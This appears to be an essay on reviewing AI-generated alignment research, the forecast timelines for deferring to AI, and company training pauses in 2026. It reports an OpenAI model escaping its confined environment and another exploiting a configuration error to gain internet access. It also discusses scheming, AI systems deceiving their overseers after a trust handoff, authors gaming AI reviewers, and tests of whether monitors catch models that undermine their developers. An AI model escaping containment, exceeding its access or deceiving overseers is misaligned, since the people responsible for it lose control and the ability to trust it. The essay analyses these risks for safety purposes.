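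The main objection to AI review is that a reviewer may miss the same errors the author did, especially when both are copies of the same model. A reviewer that catches 64% of errors, the AAAI system's rate, leaves 36%. A second reviewer with the same rate and independent mistakes would reduce this to 13%, and a third to 5%. If every reviewer misses the same errors, 36% will remain however many are added.

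In a recent case, a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, contained a mistake that survived human review and 12 rounds of AI review. Nie and colleagues' system eventually found it. If each AI round had had an independent 20% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only 7% of the time. Nie and colleagues report the case as a success for their method, so it isn't typical, but it does show that repeated AI reviews can't be counted as independent checks.

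Authors can also exploit an AI reviewer's weaknesses, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Some AAAI respondents worried that authors would start writing papers to please AI reviewers. Ordinary content can also distract a model. In the audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers scored papers slightly higher and found fewer errors when they received the figures as well as the text. Training agents on an AI reviewer's approval would reward them for exploiting such weaknesses, just as training them on human approval would.

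One reply is to use a different company's model as the reviewer. This should help with quirks of a single model, but the 12 rounds in the Manin case already used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it was a different way of searching for errors that worked.

AI reviewers can score a paper differently even when they notice the same things in it. sanand0's *Research Analysis* found that three AI reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by an average of 2.4 points on a six-point scale. The reviewers' average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, so much of the disagreement may have come from some being more generous than others. A company choosing a second reviewer would learn more by measuring how many of the first one's missed errors it catches.

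Checking claims by experiment is a stronger reply, because a program's output doesn't depend on what the reviewer expects. FactReview accepts a run as evidence only if it uses the same data, metric and model as the claim it tests. The system can fix file paths and install missing software, but can't change the experiment. It marked 6.8% of flawed or doubtful claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex agent with the same instructions and budget.

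AI has become much better at reproducing published results. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that success rates on this benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Papers outside a benchmark are harder. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that agents at SAI Labs tried to reproduce claims from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34.

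When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the claim may be false, the data may be missing, or the agent may have made a mistake, and a person often has to find out which. Some experiments are also too expensive to repeat. FactReview retrains models only for a paper's central claims, and only if the budget allows. Even a successful reproduction doesn't show whether the experiment measured the right thing, which is often the hardest question in alignment research.

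The last reply is to keep people checking some of the work. Anthropic combines automated reviews of its software with human review where it matters most. The AAAI responses and the bugs on claude.ai suggest that people and AI miss different things, so a human check can add more than another AI review. But a company that pays for a human review could easily get one written by AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites an analysis in which an AI detector classified about 21% of reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated.

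Testers can find out whether a filter is losing valid results by mixing in results already known to be valid and counting how many it discards. This is more efficient than reading a random sample of the discarded work. In the earlier example, the untrained filter discards 569 research candidates, only one of which is valid, so a person who read 50 of them would have a 9% chance of finding it.

Planted errors can test the reviewers in the same way. With 100 of them, a company could estimate the share its AI reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. It wouldn't have to plant more as its agents produce more reports, because the number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. But people would have to keep inventing new kinds of error, because a high score on the old ones may mean only that the reviewers have learned to recognise them.

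## How much time the forecasts leave for building trust

Some forecasters expect AI to take over much of AI research in little more than a year. Whether that leaves enough time to build trust depends on two periods that are easy to confuse. The first is lead time, which is how long people have before it becomes hard to avoid deferring to AI. People need that time to test AI systems, check the systems' research and decide how far to rely on them.

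The second period begins once people defer to the AI systems. The systems then need enough of a head start over risks from outside the company, such as a less careful rival building a dangerous model, to make their successors safe. A company could have years of lead time but almost no head start.

### Months until the forecast events

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is 15 months from December 2026. The table shows the other main forecasts in months from December 2026.

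| Forecast event | Date | Months from December 2026 | What it means for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the framing of alignment questions (Africa) | Not before September 2027 | At least 9 | Agents no longer wait for people's questions, so the queue can grow faster |
| Most human researchers can't contribute (AI 2027, at 70 to 90% of the story's pace) | September 2027 to May 2028 | 9 to 17 | People may still be able to check work they couldn't have done |
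| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | 15 | People still supervise, with more to read |
| AI automates months-long projects (Hinton, Bengio and others) | Mid-2028 | 18 | Each report covers more work, but the number of reports is unknown |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | 18 | People can still choose experiments and interpret them |
| AI builds its successor without people (Clark, about 60% likely) | End of 2028 | 24 | The company has stopped reviewing, whether or not it had to |
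| Automated coder (Lifland) | Mid-2030 | 42 | As for Kokotajlo |
| AI does over 99% of AI research and development (Kwa) | 2032 | About 66 | People do the small remainder, which could include review |

Of the forecast events, only Clark's requires a company to defer. A company could reach any of the other events while still able to review the research, or it could lose track of the research long before then. In the earlier example of a team whose agents double their output every four months, a backlog would start in December 2027.

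A company can't spend its whole lead time testing the system it will defer to, because that system doesn't exist yet. Before March 2028, the company can design tests, train reviewers and practise on weaker models. The final assessment has to happen after the system is ready and before the company starts to rely on it.

### What Greenblatt thinks deference requires

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt uses deference to mean letting AI do virtually all the work of developing better-aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks rushing this would be hugely risky and would much rather gain more time. If a company can't do that, he thinks deferring to a suitable AI is probably its best option.

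A suitable AI must not be scheming. It must also be good at messy conceptual work that nobody can check, such as planning how to handle AI risk, and must really try to do it well. Greenblatt's rough target is an AI with the judgement of top human safety researchers, sustained over the equivalent of decades of work. These researchers disagree a lot, but he guesses that matching the judgement of any of several well-known ones would be enough.

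The first AI can be imperfect as long as it is good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned than itself, because they can then do the same for theirs. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but nobody knows how good the first AI would have to be.

He would defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. Waiting for a faster system would also save little time, because if people need a few months to make deference safe, it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

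Greenblatt puts the chance that AI manages the risks at more than 90%, followed by a question mark, given a good first system and a small or moderate head start, such as one month. In a month, an AI working at 50 times human speed would do about four years of work, and a company could run thousands of copies.

The 90% applies only if the first system is good enough. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of having such a system, and deferring to any other always ends in disaster. Its overall chance of success is then 45%. An unlimited head start could raise this to at most 50%. Better preparation that raised the chance of a good first system to 80% would bring the overall chance to 72%.

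The head start the AI needs depends on how much extra work it takes to keep new models trustworthy. Suppose the AI can build a more capable successor in two weeks. If making that successor trustworthy takes as much work as building it, the AI needs two more weeks with the same computing power. If it takes ten times as much, the AI needs 20 more weeks, and a one-month head start is far too short. Greenblatt thinks the extra work could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the work of building the model, though he expects it to shrink eventually. The AI could also gain time by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to act.

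### Tests for work that nobody can check

Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test, all of which assume that people have ruled out scheming in some other way.

One test is to have the AI do research in a field that people understand better than alignment. For example, testers could train a model on data that excludes recent string theory and see whether it makes sensible progress from the older work. They could also use unpublished conceptual research, which Greenblatt mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have.

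Testers could also give the AI real alignment tasks, starting with small ones, or set traps that make cheating easy. Such tests need few resources and should catch the more obvious faults, but they would miss subtler ones.

Testers could deliberately supervise a model badly during training and measure how much worse it behaves. If weaker supervision makes little difference, they have some reason to trust the model on tasks that are harder to supervise, but if its behaviour gets much worse, they should expect trouble on those tasks.

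People could also run a long trial. If the AI will work alone for five months after people defer to it, a one-month trial would be a fifth as long. But Greenblatt thinks that in some fields, people will need many months or years to check a project that represents years of work. A single copy running at 50 times human speed does 50 months of human work in a one-month trial. If checking that work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people need five months to check it.

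He expects this testing to be a huge mess if a company has only a few months, and much easier if it has a few years. Transformer adds that the people best able to build such tests are probably busy with alignment research. It also compares testing AI to medicine, where about 90% of drugs tested on animals fail in human trials.

### Ways to pass on the work

A company could give an AI the whole job of making far more capable systems safe, or it could ask the AI only to build a slightly better successor, which would then build the next one. It could also start by asking the AI whether people should trust it with either job.

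The second approach makes each step easier, but small risks add up. If each system has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten successors in a row are trustworthy is about 60%. The third approach is useful only if the AI is honest and knows which considerations matter, which is much of what people were trying to find out.

In each case, the company needs to show that the AI would do the job better than its own staff and be at least as trustworthy. It might argue that the AI has good aims and will keep them, or that other AI systems would catch it if it misbehaved. It might reward AI systems for reporting one another. It could also argue that more research under human supervision wouldn't change its decision, but people would first have to check much of that research.

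### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do people serious harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a person still approves them. The draft compares this to a child king who leaves everything to his vizier, so that predicting what the kingdom will do requires studying the vizier.

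In AI 2027, the trust handoff comes in September 2027, when OpenBrain uses an AI system to design and align its own successor. In the slowdown ending, the decision handoff comes by July 2028, ten months later. By then, an AI has negotiated a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge has raised no objections.

If the real world moves at 70 to 90% of the story's pace, the trust handoff falls between December 2027 and October 2028, 12 to 22 months after December 2026. The decision handoff falls between November 2028 and December 2029, 23 to 36 months after December 2026. Like the earlier dates based on the story, these are probably too early.

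The trust handoff matters more for review because, once it happens, people may be unable to stop an AI that was deceiving them. They might not notice the handoff, since executives would still hold meetings and sign off on plans for months.

The AI Futures Project expects the people in charge of AI to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late. For a while, AI systems could be powerful enough to take over while people still slowed useful work by insisting on approving it. Greenblatt replies in the comments that handing over trust could be a good idea even with a serious chance that the AI is scheming, if the alternatives are worse.

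Another commenter doubts that trust handoff is an event. A company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, but few people would say that its shareholders had handed trust over to them. Nobody is likely to announce when they hand trust over to AI, and without a clear dividing line nobody could show that a predicted date was wrong. The commenter would rather measure how much oversight remains and how good the checks are.

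This is a strong objection to forecasting a single date, but it is still necessary to watch for the change, and a gradual loss of oversight may be easier to miss than a sudden one. A company could record each month how many of its AI systems' important decisions people reviewed and how many they changed.

### Which steps take calendar time

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is able to do it. This expectation depends on the assumption that a lack of capability is holding alignment research back, so more capable AI would speed it up as the risks grow. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues instead that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

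Anthropic's August experiment is evidence against a strong version of this view, because agents made rapid progress on ten alignment failures within 48 hours. But people had already chosen the problems and checked the benchmarks. Research without a score would also require experienced reviewers, access for outsiders and agreed standards, which a company couldn't create in a few weeks by running more agents.

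Outside evaluation gives an idea of how long such work takes. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether models have tried to do so, and they will test whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

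Building a track record takes time because people have to check the work. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen reports and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the reports have one. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 reports with no serious fault. At five hours a report, a team with 400 review hours a week would finish 300 reports in about four weeks and 3,000 in about nine months. These confidence levels hold only if the reviewers would recognise a serious fault.

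By then the record would describe an old model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two newer models seven weeks later, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Step | Approximate duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a small training experiment | Hours | Half-hour training runs in Anthropic's August study |
| Evaluate a model on 1,000 agent runs | 1 to 2 weeks | METR's usual evaluation |
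| Check 300 reports | 4 weeks | 5 hours each, 400 hours a week |
| Investigate from outside | 4 months | Apollo's team at OpenAI |
| Check 3,000 reports | 9 months | 5 hours each, 400 hours a week |
| Train a new reviewer | At least 1 year | Minimum experience in Anthropic's comparison with 28 researchers |
| Double the number of researchers | 32 months | Growth from 2018 to 2025 |
| Develop and run tests for deference without rushing | A few years | Greenblatt |

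Many of these steps can overlap, and 15 months is enough for most of them, but not for making the field much larger. If the number of researchers kept growing at its past rate, it would rise by about 38% by March 2028 and reach 2.5 times its present level by mid-2030. The difference between Kokotajlo's forecast and Lifland's therefore matters most for training reviewers and developing tests, which a company can't leave until the last few months.

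### Attempts to buy time in 2026

In June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that alignment research can keep up. It expected to pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments took decades to build ways to verify arms treaties, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

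In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should take the less drastic step of improving their models more slowly, to give work on preventing risks time to catch up.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had already paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its confined environment. Axios reported that part of the pause, covering training for models close to release, was two weeks long.

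OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

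OpenAI used the time to improve security. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training models offline and using the company's strongest models to look for ways to escape. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds, The Insider reports, and now requires an approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent. These measures could prevent another escape. But the September pause was far shorter than Apollo's four-month investigation, and the new safety cases may give reviewers more work.

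On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects have continued.

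Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Even 90 days would be too short for an investigation like Apollo's unless the evaluators started before training ended.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would address the difficulty of review more directly than a fixed delay, but only if someone could measure how much smarter than people a system was.

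Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date or check that the company obeys its 14-day rule. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. The blog's author accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside companies could check such dates only if they had access to training records.

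### What a one-year delay would buy

A delay postpones a backlog only if it slows the growth of research output. The table shows how different kinds of one-year delay, all starting immediately, would affect the earlier example.

| What happens during the year | Backlog starts after |
|---|---|
| No delay | 12 months |
| Training of new models stops, but agents' output still doubles every 4 months | 12 months |
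| Output doubles every 8 months instead of 4 | 18 months |
| Output stays at its present level | 24 months |
| Output stays level and reviewer numbers double every 32 months, during the year and after it | About 27 months |

Pausing training might not slow output, because a company can run more copies of the models it already has. The pause could still help reviewers by giving them an extra year to study those models before models that are harder to understand arrived. Holding output constant would delay the backlog by the full year, but would have little other benefit unless people used the time to train reviewers or improve review methods.

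A delay helps much less if it starts after the backlog does. If output in the example stopped growing four months after the crossing, it would still be twice what reviewers can read, and another 4,200 unread reports would pile up within a year. To clear the backlog, the company would have to cut output by more than half.

### The case against slowing down

Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. A company can pause alone at any time, but this would mostly change which developer leads. WPXI reports that Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and expects the technology to bring great benefits.

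A pause by one company also shortens its lead. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes in his essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leader is three months ahead and delays for six weeks while its rivals continue, about seven weeks of its lead remain. If its AI will need a month to manage the risks after people defer to it, the company has less than three weeks for its final assessment. A coordinated delay would avoid this, which is the best argument for the verification that Anthropic wants.

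Some critics object to who controls the slowdown. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic promotes better safety practices but also encourages other companies to race by racing itself. These objections support outside control over the pace, not going faster.

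People could also waste a delay. Greenblatt worries that companies will keep making their models more capable while putting off work on how to defer to them safely, because handing over control sounds more frightening than building a better model. They would then have to defer to a more dangerous system, with no better way to tell whether they could trust it.
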